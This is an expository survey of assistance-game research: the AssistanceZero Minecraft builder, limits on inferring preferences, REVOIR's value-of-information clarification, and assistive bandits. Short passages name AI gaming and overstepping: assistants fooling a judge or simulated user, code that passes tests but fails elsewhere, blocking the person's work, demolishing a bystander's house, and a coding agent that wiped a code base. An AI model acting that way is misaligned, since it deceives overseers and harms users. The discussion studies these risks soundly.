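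These incentives can conflict with the benefit of using what she knows. Emmons and colleagues simulated a person choosing among five products. She saw half of each product's value, and the assistant saw the other half for some of them. When her choices were almost random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the products, which effectively made the choice for her. When she chose more carefully, hiding too many wasted what she knew. It was worth hiding more products when the assistant knew more that she didn't.

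Open communication removes two of the three reasons. If the assistant can tell her everything it knows without time or effort on either side, there is always a best pair of policies in which it hides nothing and she can take what she sees at face value. If she can also tell the assistant her preferences, it doesn't need to test her with false options. But these results assume the person chooses perfectly, so they don't cover the third reason. Emmons and colleagues add that real messages take time and effort to read, and that people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other, so they expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text messages.

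The harm that hiding information can do also depends on what the person knows about the assistant's policy. If she knows that it removes only versions that won't work, she can tell from the shorter list which versions will. Emmons and colleagues prove that if she knows the assistant's policy and the rules of the game, she can form accurate probabilities about the world even when the assistant hides things. She may be less certain, but she won't be systematically misled. If she is wrong about the policy, this guarantee no longer holds, and she may take a list shortened for some other reason as good advice.

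For real systems, Emmons and colleagues suggest that an assistant could tell users when it is hiding something and let them override that choice. In the list of versions, the assistant could state how many it has left out and why, with a button to show them all.

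## Helping without being told the goal in a Minecraft building game

The games so far involved either a few recipes or a single plan to approve. *AssistanceZero*, a 2025 project by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley, uses a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of cubes. A person builds a house with an assistant that hasn't seen the plans. There are about $10^{400}$ possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

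The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Each cell holds one of ten kinds of block, including air. The state also includes where the two players stand and what they carry. At each step, each player can do nothing, move one cell, place a block or break one. That makes over 20,000 actions, most of them impossible at any given moment. The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint over the site. The assistant sees the site and the person's actions but not the blueprint, which corresponds to θ.

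The reward depends on the *edit distance* $d(s, \theta)$, the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current site $s$ into the house θ:

$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

Here $s'$ is the site after both players have acted. A correct action earns both players 1 point and an incorrect one loses them 1, whichever player takes it. Over a game, the points add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, so help is valuable mainly because the discount makes earlier points worth more. The reward has no term for the person's effort or for any pleasure she might get from building the roof herself.

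### Why trial and error teaches the assistant to do nothing

Once the researchers had fixed a model of the person, the assistant's problem was a POMDP, as in the paperclip game. They first tried *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard algorithm that plays many games and makes an action more likely if it was followed by more reward than expected. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint, but it learned to do almost nothing when it couldn't.

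If a block has probability $p$ of being right, placing it earns $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above one half. An untrained assistant is usually wrong, so it learns most readily from its early games that placing and breaking blocks loses points. It is much harder to learn from the rewards that the human's actions reveal the house. If she places a correct block while the assistant places a wrong one, both receive 0, and even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point. PPO has to learn both to predict the house and to act on the prediction from this single noisy reward.

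In the best of many variants, the assistant built 7 per cent of the house. This variant rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself and gave it an extra training signal for choosing the right kind of block. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding only the assistant's own blocks could be dangerous, because it gives the assistant a reason to stop the person from placing blocks.

### Predicting the house and choosing a move separately

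Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess. AlphaZero uses *tree search*: before each move, it simulates many possible continuations and compares the results. The search has to know what happens after each move and how much that is worth. In chess the rules supply both. In the building game, what happens next depends on the person and what it is worth depends on the blueprint, so a neural network estimates them from the history of play. It has four outputs:

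- a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- the total reward that the pair can expect from here on;
- a probability for each kind of block in each cell of the finished house;
- a probability for each action the person could take next.

The third output, ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells, replaces the belief over θ. It takes only 11,000 numbers, whereas no computer could store a probability for each of $10^{400}$ houses. These numbers can't represent a belief that the walls are either all stone or all wood, but the game scores each cell separately, so the expected reward of placing a block depends only on the probabilities for that cell. When the person places a wooden block, the network can revise its predictions for the rest of the wall.

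Each simulated continuation starts from the current site. The search picks an assistant action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, draws a human action from the network's prediction, and works out the resulting site. If the network gives stone a probability of 0.7 in some cell, placing stone there counts as 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. When the search reaches a new situation, it uses the network's estimate of the remaining reward to update its estimates for the moves that led there. After 100 continuations, it favours the move it tried most often.

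Training then pushes the network's suggested actions towards the moves the search ranked highest. It also corrects the network's predicted house using the true blueprint, which the training program has for every practice game. The network thus learns directly which blocks were right, rather than from the points alone.

The table shows average results on houses that were not in the training set, with a program that imitates people in the person's role.

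| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard version | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated person 42 actions, and the pair completed more of the house. It did just as well when the researchers turned off search during the test, so its advantage comes from what the network learned rather than from extra computing at each move. A version without memory of earlier moves built nothing useful.

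This method isn't guaranteed to find a good policy, unlike the algorithms that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues devised for repeated games. With those algorithms, the pair's average reward over many rounds approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best pair of policies would have earned. Halving the shortfall from that level takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players share a string of random numbers. But the person also has to follow a prescribed algorithm, and the computing time grows with the number of states, so the guarantee would be of no practical use here if each possible house counted as a state.

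### Eight models of the person

The simulated person bears more directly on the assumption that the human model is correct than any other part of this project. To build one, the researchers recorded 18 games by five people. In half the games the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers then compared eight models of three types.

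The two *reward-based* models learned to build houses by reinforcement learning, without any human data. One used PPO with added randomness, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, and the other used AlphaZero. The three *imitation* models learned to copy people's actions, one from the games played alone, one from the games with a helper, and one from both. The three *combined* models use a method called piKL, which starts from an imitation model's probabilities and uses tree search to shift them towards actions that earn more reward.

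The table's prediction error is the same loss as in preference learning, averaged over the person's actions. For the imitation and combined types, the table shows the versions based on all 18 games.

| Builder | Prediction error | Built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-based (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
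| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Combined | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-based models build far too fast and predict people's actions very badly. The PPO model's error is higher than the 9.9 that a model would get by giving 20,000 actions equal probability, because it assigns high probability to actions the person doesn't take.

The imitation model gives the player's actual next action a typical probability of about 15 per cent, which is good with so many actions available. But it builds too slowly, probably because each small mistake takes it further from the recorded situations it learned to copy. The combined model predicts almost as well, at about 14 per cent, and builds nearly as fast as real people. The researchers picked the balance between imitation and reward after looking at both measures, which makes this match less impressive.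 With another setting, the combined model built 60 per cent of the house in five minutes.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. The combined models produced the best assistants and the reward-based ones the worst. An assistant trained only with near-perfect builders hasn't learned to allow for mistakes, so it may treat a misplaced block as part of the design.

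The combined model is close to a literal person, because its search assumes that the assistant will do nothing. Any teaching in its behaviour must come from the recordings.

### Three explanations of the same behaviour

The experimenters knew the goal behind every action because they had assigned each of the five people a blueprint of the house to build. They could therefore distinguish a mistake from a design choice, which they could not have done from the recordings alone if people had built whatever they liked.

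Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this in general. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her skills, habits and biases. An observer who watches her for long enough can learn her policy π, what she would do in every situation. But all he then knows about her goals is that

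$$p(R) = \pi$$

and for any reward function at all, some planner makes this true.

Suppose a builder leaves a gap in a stone wall. It could be a window or an oversight. Here are three pairs of planner and reward function that fit everything she does:

| Planner | Reward | What the gap means |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: acts the same way whatever the reward | 0 for every action | Nothing, because she doesn't want anything |
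| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wanted the gap |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wanted anything except the gap |

Each pair predicts her actions perfectly, and so does the ordinary explanation that she wants a particular house and sometimes makes mistakes. But an assistant that believed the greedy pair would preserve all her mistakes, and one that believed the anti-greedy pair would try to stop her from placing any block. Watching her build more houses can't help the observer tell whether she wants what she is building, because the pairs already fit what she would do in every situation. The trade-off between β and the size of the reward, described in the first section, is a milder form of the same problem, in which the observer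 couldn't tell how strongly she preferred coffee.

These explanations seem absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simplicity doesn't rule them out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and the three in the table contain very little else. Even the true pair could be changed by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner pursue the opposite of its reward. The behaviour would be the same and the program hardly any longer, but an assistant would work against her if it believed the reversed pair.

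The proofs assume a reasonable choice of programming language. The further claim that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones is argued but not proved. The argument is that the true explanation has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay for something, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

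People still infer each other's goals all the time, and they often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what counts as a goal or a mistake that can't come from observation alone. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. The call fits both of these opposite goals. We could tell which one she has by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards, but only if we assume that she then acts sensibly on what she wants.

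The same ambiguity can hide manipulation. If an advertisement changes what someone buys, she may like the product, or the advertisement may have overridden her judgement. Her purchases are consistent with both explanations, but a system that takes purchases as evidence of preference will assume she likes the product.

### Learning from people whose goals are known

The theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing about the planner or the reward, and its authors think that a few modest assumptions plus enough data may be sufficient. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a designer can get around this limit either by assuming a planner, as most methods do, or by collecting behaviour from people whose rewards she already knows and learning how behaviour relates to reward.

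Assuming a model of how people plan is risky when inferring rewards from their behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues cite proofs that a wrong model almost always leads to a wrong reward function, and that in tasks with continuous actions even a tiny error in the model can cause an enormous error in the reward. Their own method uses known rewards to train a network that infers rewards directly from behaviour, without an explicit model of planning. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards about as well as the demonstrations allowed, even when the demonstrations were very poor.

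AssistanceZero also uses known goals, in two ways. The imitation models learn from the assigned blueprints how people build a given house, and the assistant's network learns from the blueprints of the practice games to infer the house from actions. This replaces the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe with two assumptions that are easier to accept. One is that people who were told to build a house wanted to build it. The other is that they would behave the same way with goals of their own, since Schwarzer and colleagues' guarantee holds only if training and use involve the same kind of behaviour.

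The second assumption seems doubtful for houses. Someone designing her own house might repeatedly put up walls to see how they look and then take them down, which someone copying a blueprint has no reason to do. An experimenter can't easily check how much this matters, because he would need to know what she wanted at each point.

Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* presents an open-source demonstration based on this game. It claims that learning from players' actions scales better than RLHF because nobody has to label anything by hand. But in the game, the blueprint already serves as the label. In other settings, someone would first have to find out what people wanted, which may be more work than comparing clips.

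### The test with real builders

The researchers compared their assistant with one trained to imitate a human helper, using the method behind many language models. They first trained a network to predict a simulated builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, much as autocomplete predicts the next word. They then used *supervised fine-tuning* to make it imitate the experienced player who had helped in nine of the recorded games. When the combined model stood in for the person, it needed 245 actions alone, 241 with the fine-tuned assistant and 179 with the assistant trained with AssistanceZero, which built 26 per cent of the house.

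Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human player, in varying orders and without being told which partner they had. None of the partners could see the blueprint. People rated their helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Partner | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
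|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned assistant | 1.7 | ±0.3 |
| AssistanceZero assistant | 3.1 | ±0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | ±0.5 |

With the AssistanceZero assistant, people also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than when they built alone (p < 0.05, one-sided).

Nobody had programmed the assistant's most useful habits. When a person outlined a foundation, the assistant dug out the inside, and when she started a roof, it continued building it while she worked elsewhere. In one game, it built the stone walls one block too high. After the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others. This impressed participants, and Laidlaw and colleagues present it as learning from corrections.

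The assistant can learn this way even if the person isn't trying to teach it. Someone who only wants the walls to match the blueprint would still break a block that is too high, so the assistant can take her action literally and infer that the wall should be lower. This makes breaking a block a fairly safe signal. The pauses in the cooking game, by contrast, meant something only if both players expected them to.

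The study has no RLHF baseline, although the project presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF normally trains a single agent, and that an evaluator couldn't sensibly judge one move at a time because more than half of the assistant's actions are just steps in some direction. But Christiano and colleagues had their evaluators compare short clips, and something similar might work here. The comparison with fine-tuning is also uneven, because the fine-tuned assistant had nine games of human help to imitate, while AssistanceZero practised for about 8 million simulated steps. The results show that practising with a good simulated person is much better than copying a few recordings, but they don't show how either compares with training on evaluators' feedback.

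Most of the assumptions from the first section hold by design. The blueprint stays fixed and is always on the person's screen, the test houses come from the same collection as the training houses, both players see the whole site, and only one person has a goal. The study therefore mainly tests whether the human model is good enough.

Mistakes in the game can also be undone. A wrong block loses a point and breaking it regains the point, so a bad guess wastes only time. *MindZero* (2026) studies a helper in a smaller game where a person wants to bring two coloured blocks together. There, a late guess leaves little time to help, while a wrong early guess can incur a large penalty because the helper works towards the wrong goal before it changes course. An assistant that learned in the Minecraft game might act too hastily in a kitchen, where some mistakes, such as baking the wrong pie, can't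 be undone.

### Human models for other assistants

The researchers propose training language models in the same way, and the choice of human model seems to matter there too. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small language model in conversations with different simulated users, then tested them with 283 real people.

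One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. The assistant that practised with it earned higher scores in training, but real people preferred that assistant to the untrained version only 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Another simulated user had learned from real users' messages, and people preferred the assistant that practised with it to the untrained version 58 per cent of the time. Suh and colleagues think the role-played user is too predictable, while real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Using a larger model improved the simulator that learned from real messages but not the role-played one. *AssistanceZero* supports this, reporting that human data improved the model of the person more than better planning did.

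However, these users' goals were inferred rather than assigned: a language model read each conversation and summarized what the user seemed to want. The judges who scored the assistant saw this summary, but the assistant didn't. The normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann require are therefore in the model's reading of the conversations, where they are hard to inspect. The simulated users in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also rate the assistant after every turn from the user's point of view, so such assumptions can enter through the ratings too.

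A different approach is to help without working out the goal. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) use only existing text to train a coding assistant to increase the user's *empowerment*, her ability to bring about the changes she wants. They want the assistant to leave important decisions to her. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time (p = 0.015), and it made 38 per cent fewer suggestions.

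This avoids having to separate her goals from her mistakes, but it still assumes that more options are good for her. It can also harm other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant that increases its user's empowerment can reduce a bystander's. In a shared Minecraft world, an assistant could give its user more room to build by demolishing someone else's house.

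## Asking or acting on an ambiguous request to a language assistant

The Minecraft assistant could only watch and build. An assistant that uses language can also ask the person what she means, but every question takes some of her time, and she might rather see a first attempt and correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as an assistance game. Here θ is the user's intent, written in ordinary language. The state includes the conversation so far, and messages count as actions. The shared reward is how well the outcome serves the intent, minus the burden of the conversation on the user.

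### What a question is worth

Suppose a user tells her assistant to send a report to Sam, and she knows two people named Sam. From her earlier messages, the assistant estimates a probability of 0.8 that she means Sam Lee and 0.2 that she means Sam Price. Sending the report to the right Sam gains 10 points, and sending it to the wrong one loses 10. Asking her which Sam she means loses 1 point, because she has to read and answer the question.

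If nobody can recall the email, sending it to Sam Lee at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average. Asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the assistant should ask. The *value of information* of the question is the expected improvement from hearing the answer. Here it is 10 − 6 = 4, which is more than the 1 subtracted for asking.

Now suppose the assistant prepares a draft, which the user always reads before it goes out. If the address is wrong, she loses 2 points by correcting it. Filling in Sam Lee's address is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 9.6, while asking is still worth 9, so the assistant should fill in the address without asking.

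If $p$ is the probability of the likeliest intent, $c$ the cost of a question and $L$ the loss from acting on the wrong intent, the assistant should ask when

$$(1 - p)\,L > c$$

$L$ is 20 points for the final email and 2 for the draft. The assistant should therefore ask about the final email unless it is at least 95 per cent sure, and about the draft only if it is less than 50 per cent sure. With two Sams, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50 per cent, so the assistant never needs to ask about the draft.

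Leaving aside the burden of asking, the value of information can't be negative for an assistant that always picks the best action given what it knows, because at worst the answer doesn't change its choice. The same reasoning applies in the off-switch game.

### How REVOIR estimates it

Nobody can list every intent behind an open-ended request, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' algorithm, REVOIR, uses a language model to generate a few possible intents (five in their question-answering test). The model rates each intent from 0 to 10 on how well it fits the conversation, and the assistant turns the ratings into probabilities.

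The model then writes several candidate questions. For each question and each intent, it plays a user with that intent and writes the reply she would give. The assistant updates its belief $b$ to a new belief $b'$ after each imagined reply, works out what it would do next and scores the result against the possible intents. The value of asking is the average over these replies, minus the costs:

$$V^{\text{ask}}(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{act}}(b') - C(\text{question}) - C(\text{reply})\big]$$

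If an action is final, the value of acting, $V^{\text{act}}(b)$, is just its expected reward $R(b)$. If the user can correct it, the assistant also imagines her corrections and values a second attempt:

$$V^{\text{act}}(b) = R(b) + \mathbb{E}\big[R(b') - C(\text{correction})\big]$$

The second term applies only when she makes a correction. In the email draft, the first attempt contributes 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the corrected one 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 1.6. REVOIR asks a question when $V^{\text{ask}}$ is higher than $V^{\text{act}}$ and acts otherwise. It looks only one step ahead, so it can undervalue a question that helps mainly by leading to a better second question.

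The true intent may not be among the five the model proposes. This coverage problem is less severe than in the first section, because the model can propose new intents after each reply.

### Ambiguous questions

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 questions with several valid readings. For example, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" could refer to the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. One language model played the user, who knew which reading she meant, and a judge scored the final answer from 0 to 1. In one version of the test, the conversation ended after the first answer, and in the other, the user could correct it.

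The table gives the results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The prompted agent writes a line of reasoning before each step and decides for itself whether to ask. The information-gain method is REVOIR with its aim changed to becoming more certain of the intent. The threshold method keeps asking until its belief is concentrated enough.

| Method | Questions (answer final) | Score | Questions (answer correctable) | Corrections | Score |
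|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, tight word limits | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, loose word limits | 5.18 | 0.550 | 2.40 | 1.23 | 0.569 |
| Information gain, tight limits | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, loose limits | 8.18 | 0.529 | 7.77 | 1.48 | 0.556 |
| Threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| Prompted agent | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
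| Fine-tuned to ask | 3.28 | 0.451 | 4.14 | 0.83 | 0.493 |
| Never asks | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |

REVOIR asked about half as many questions when the user could correct its answers. Its total of questions and corrections fell from 5.2 to 3.6 with loose limits but rose from 1.9 to 2.2 with tight limits. The total rose for every other method that asked questions.

With this small model, the prompted agent scored about as well as REVOIR but needed roughly twice as many questions and corrections as REVOIR with tight limits. With two stronger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR scored higher than the prompted agents.

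The word limits are a crude measure of a conversation's burden. In the tight setting, the limit is 100 words per message for the assistant and 50 for the user. A message up to the limit carries no penalty, and the penalty then rises to 1 at twice the limit. This penalizes the assistant for long messages but not for interrupting the user with short ones.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran the prompted agent on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, it asked very few questions, and its score didn't improve consistently. They found similar trends with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They attribute this to the models using the extra reasoning to improve their answers rather than to check whether they have understood the question.

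Instead of asking or guessing, an assistant can answer several readings of a request at once. By doing this, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite outscored all the interactive methods without asking anything, when it used more than minimal reasoning. For the Santa question, it listed the actors from four versions. The judge didn't penalize length. This is sensible when the user can skim a list for the line she needs, but not when the assistant has to choose one action, such as which Sam to send a confidential report to.

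### Breakfast preferences

The second test, ADAPT, uses a simulated household robot that prepares breakfast for a person with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. The score is the percentage of the person's preferences that the breakfast satisfies. All the methods used Llama-3.1-70B. "Known people" are those whose preferences appeared in the fine-tuned policies' training data or, for REVOIR, in the examples in its instructions.

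| Method | Known people | New people | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Prompted agent | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Best fine-tuned policy | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, compared with about 44 per cent for the best fine-tuned policy, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. The result for new people is a fairer comparison, because for known people REVOIR's examples included the tested person's own preferences. REVOIR also had a disadvantage, because it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other methods could ask along the way.

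Much of REVOIR's advantage depends on how it stores its belief. The figures above come from a version that gives each preference its own probability. A version that instead gives probabilities to complete sets of preferences satisfied only 33 to 36 per cent without examples, no better than the prompted agent. AssistanceZero used a simplification like the first version's, predicting each cell of the house separately.

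### Users played by language models

No person took part in any of these conversations. GPT-4o-mini played the user in the question-answering test, and REVOIR predicted the simulated user's replies with a different model and different instructions. The experiments therefore test one model of a person against another. Both models may behave in ways that real people don't, such as answering every question in one clear sentence.

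Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had the simulated user brush off one question in five, with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR kept most of its advantage, even though its model of the user didn't allow for such replies.

They also asked nine people from their university to read logged conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. These judgements matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. But people accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, and six of those 10 conflicted with the user's intended meaning. Real users may therefore correct fewer mistakes than the simulated one. When people preferred one of two answers, they agreed with the judge 72 per cent of the time, which is weak support for differences of one or two hundredths in the table of scores.

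### Information gain and trained policies

Many systems choose the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. Suppose the email assistant also assigns equal probability to the user preferring "Hi Sam" and "Hello Sam". Asking about the greeting would remove 1 bit of uncertainty, while asking which Sam she means would remove only 0.72 bits. An assistant that maximizes information gain would ask about the greeting and might then send the report to the wrong person.

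Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use a measure that avoids part of this problem. They train a small language model, the clarifier, to watch an agent handle retail requests and to interrupt with a question when something is missing. The reward for question $Q$ and answer $A$ in context $x$ is

$$\frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\Big]$$

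where $G^*$ is a written description of the user's true goal and $L$ is its length. Becoming confident of the wrong goal lowers this reward, and staying silent earns zero. But the formula still counts every word of the description equally, whether it names the recipient or the greeting. It also requires the true goal, so it works only in training.

They tested the clarifier with five different agents on retail tasks and on airline tasks, which it hadn't seen in training. It asked an average of 1.2 questions per task, and average success rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent. An untrained clarifier several times larger asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success to 23.0 per cent. Success rates were low because these agents fail for other reasons too. One of them succeeded on 15.4 per cent of tasks with vague instructions and only 18 per cent with full ones, so clarification could not have helped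 it much.

When Deng and colleagues forced the clarifier to ask more questions, success rose at first and then levelled off or fell. They attribute this to the longer conversation, which distracts the agent. The rule that information can't hurt assumes an assistant that makes perfect use of what it knows, so this result doesn't contradict it. Emmons and colleagues found the same exception for error-prone people, who sometimes make worse choices after reading a full manual.

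Training can also reward a policy directly for what the user gets. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, point out that someone who asks for a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue may care little about the food and a lot about the table. They start from a very detailed description of an image, hide some of the details and rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant questions a simulated user, who may run out of patience, and its reward is the share of the hidden details it recovers.

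These researchers did test their assistant with real people, in a preregistered study with 76 participants and 456 sessions. People who used the trained assistant matched reference images significantly better, with significantly fewer questions and in less time. This is stronger evidence than any result with simulated users, although a reference image gives people a much clearer goal than they have when making most requests.

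REVOIR needs no training for a new task, but it has to simulate several conversations before every reply, whereas training a policy does that computation in advance. In the Santa test, the fine-tuned policy scored below an assistant that never asked questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suspect that its training rewarded questions that made the reference answer more probable, which may not be the questions that improve an open-ended answer.

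### Training language models through assistance games

Ordinary RLHF gives a model little reason to ask questions, since evaluators rate single replies and a question seldom looks as helpful as an answer. *AssistanceZero*, by Laidlaw and colleagues, sketches an alternative in which designers would collect written descriptions of tasks to serve as θ. One language model would play a person with one of these tasks, and the assistant would talk with it until the simulated person ended the conversation. Another model would then read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, θ could be a set of tests the code must pass.

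Because the score would come at the end, an early question could be worth asking. Laidlaw and colleagues also expect less deception than under RLHF. An assistant that fooled the simulated person would still score poorly with the judge, and if some tests were hidden from that person, the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs the person would never notice. Both safeguards depend on the quality of the scoring, since an assistant could learn to fool the judge or to write code that passes the tests but fails elsewhere.

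Researchers have since tried several parts of this recipe. *UserRL* (2025) provides training environments in which a language model plays the user over many turns. Suh and colleagues compared such training with the usual method of rewarding one reply at a time. They found that training over many turns wasn't enough to do better, and that the assistant consistently matched or beat the usual method only when the simulated user had learned from real people's messages. Laidlaw and colleagues had mentioned training on real conversations as an optional extra, but this result suggests it is necessary.

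Whether the reward should come from a separate judge is also in question. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, small assistants did better on a checklist of task requirements when the simulated user supplied the reward than when an outside judge did, and training took less compute. But removing the outside judge removes the safeguard against deception, because an assistant can then earn the reward by fooling the simulated user.

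*GTAlign* (2025) departs from the assistance game by giving the user and the model separate payoffs. Before replying, the model estimates both payoffs for a direct answer, a question, and an answer with one follow-up question, then picks the option with the highest total. It would not ask a question that raises the user's payoff by less than it lowers its own.

Several of these projects design their simulated users to withhold information. Pranav M R and colleagues instruct theirs never to volunteer a detail, and Deng and colleagues' user reveals information only in reply to a specific question. Otherwise the assistant could earn its reward with vague questions such as "Can you tell me more?" But a real person who wants help will often explain more than the assistant asked, as the pedagogic people in earlier sections did. An assistant trained only with users who hold back may ask about things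 a real person would have mentioned anyway.

### When a correction can replace a question

With two Sams, the assistant learns as much from a correction as from an answer, because "not him" leaves only one possibility. With more than two, how much it learns depends on what the user says. Suppose she knows five Sams, and the assistant gives one of them a probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. If she corrects a wrong draft by naming the right Sam, going ahead loses 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points on average, less than the 1 point lost by asking a question. If she only says that the address is wrong, the assistant then has to ask which Sam she meant, so going ahead loses 0.4 × (2 + 1) = 1.2 points on average, and it should have asked at the start. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' simulated user always explains what she meant, which makes corrections as informative as they can be.

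She also has to notice the mistake. If the user with two Sams misses a wrong address with probability $m$, going ahead costs

$$0.2 \times \big(2(1-m) + 20m\big) = 0.4 + 3.6m$$

This exceeds the cost of a question when $m$ is above one in six. The people who checked the logged conversations accepted at least six mistaken answers out of the 18 that the simulated user had rejected, or one in three. REVOIR's estimate doesn't allow for such lapses, because it sets the chance of a correction equal to the chance that its most likely guess is wrong.

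If an action is irreversible, the user can still explain afterwards what she meant, but this way of learning helps only with later requests. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a 2025 news report about a coding agent that wiped a company's code base. If such a mistake is 1,000 times as bad as asking a question, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99.9 per cent sure. It can hardly distinguish 99 per cent from 99.9 using ratings from 0 to 10, so a fixed rule to ask before any irreversible action seems safer than a calculation. Neither of REVOIR's tests covers this case, because the worst result of a wrong action in them was a score of zero.

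The designer can often make the action reversible instead. An email program can hold a message for a minute before sending, and an assistant can move files to a bin rather than delete them. In the example, this reduces the loss caused by a mistake from 20 points to 2, so the assistant can act on a guess it would otherwise have had to check. But the delay helps only if she looks at the address in that time.

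## A person who does not yet know what she wants

Unlike the user who knew which Sam should get her report, someone who has just bought two kinds of coffee beans may not know which she prefers until she has drunk several cups of each. Asking her won't help yet, and a robot that watches her choose may conclude that she prefers a coffee she is only trying out.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a simple version of this problem. A *multi-armed bandit* is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after slot machines. It has several options, or "arms", each with its own unknown distribution of rewards. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

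1. The person asks for an option, based on what she has tried so far and how it turned out.
2. The robot sees her request and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. She sees which option it picked and receives the reward. The robot never sees the reward.

The aim is to keep the *regret* low, which here means the reward lost by not picking the best option every time:

$$\text{regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t})$$

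where μ* is the average reward of the best option and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the option the robot picked in round t. There is still a fixed θ, which describes the reward distributions, but neither player knows it at the start. The robot has to keep track of θ and also of what the person has learned about it.

### A few cups of coffee

Suppose she can have a light or a dark roast, and each cup is worth 1 if she enjoys it and 0 if she doesn't. She follows the *win-stay, lose-shift* rule, asking for the same roast after a good cup and the other one after a bad cup. The robot knows she follows this rule.

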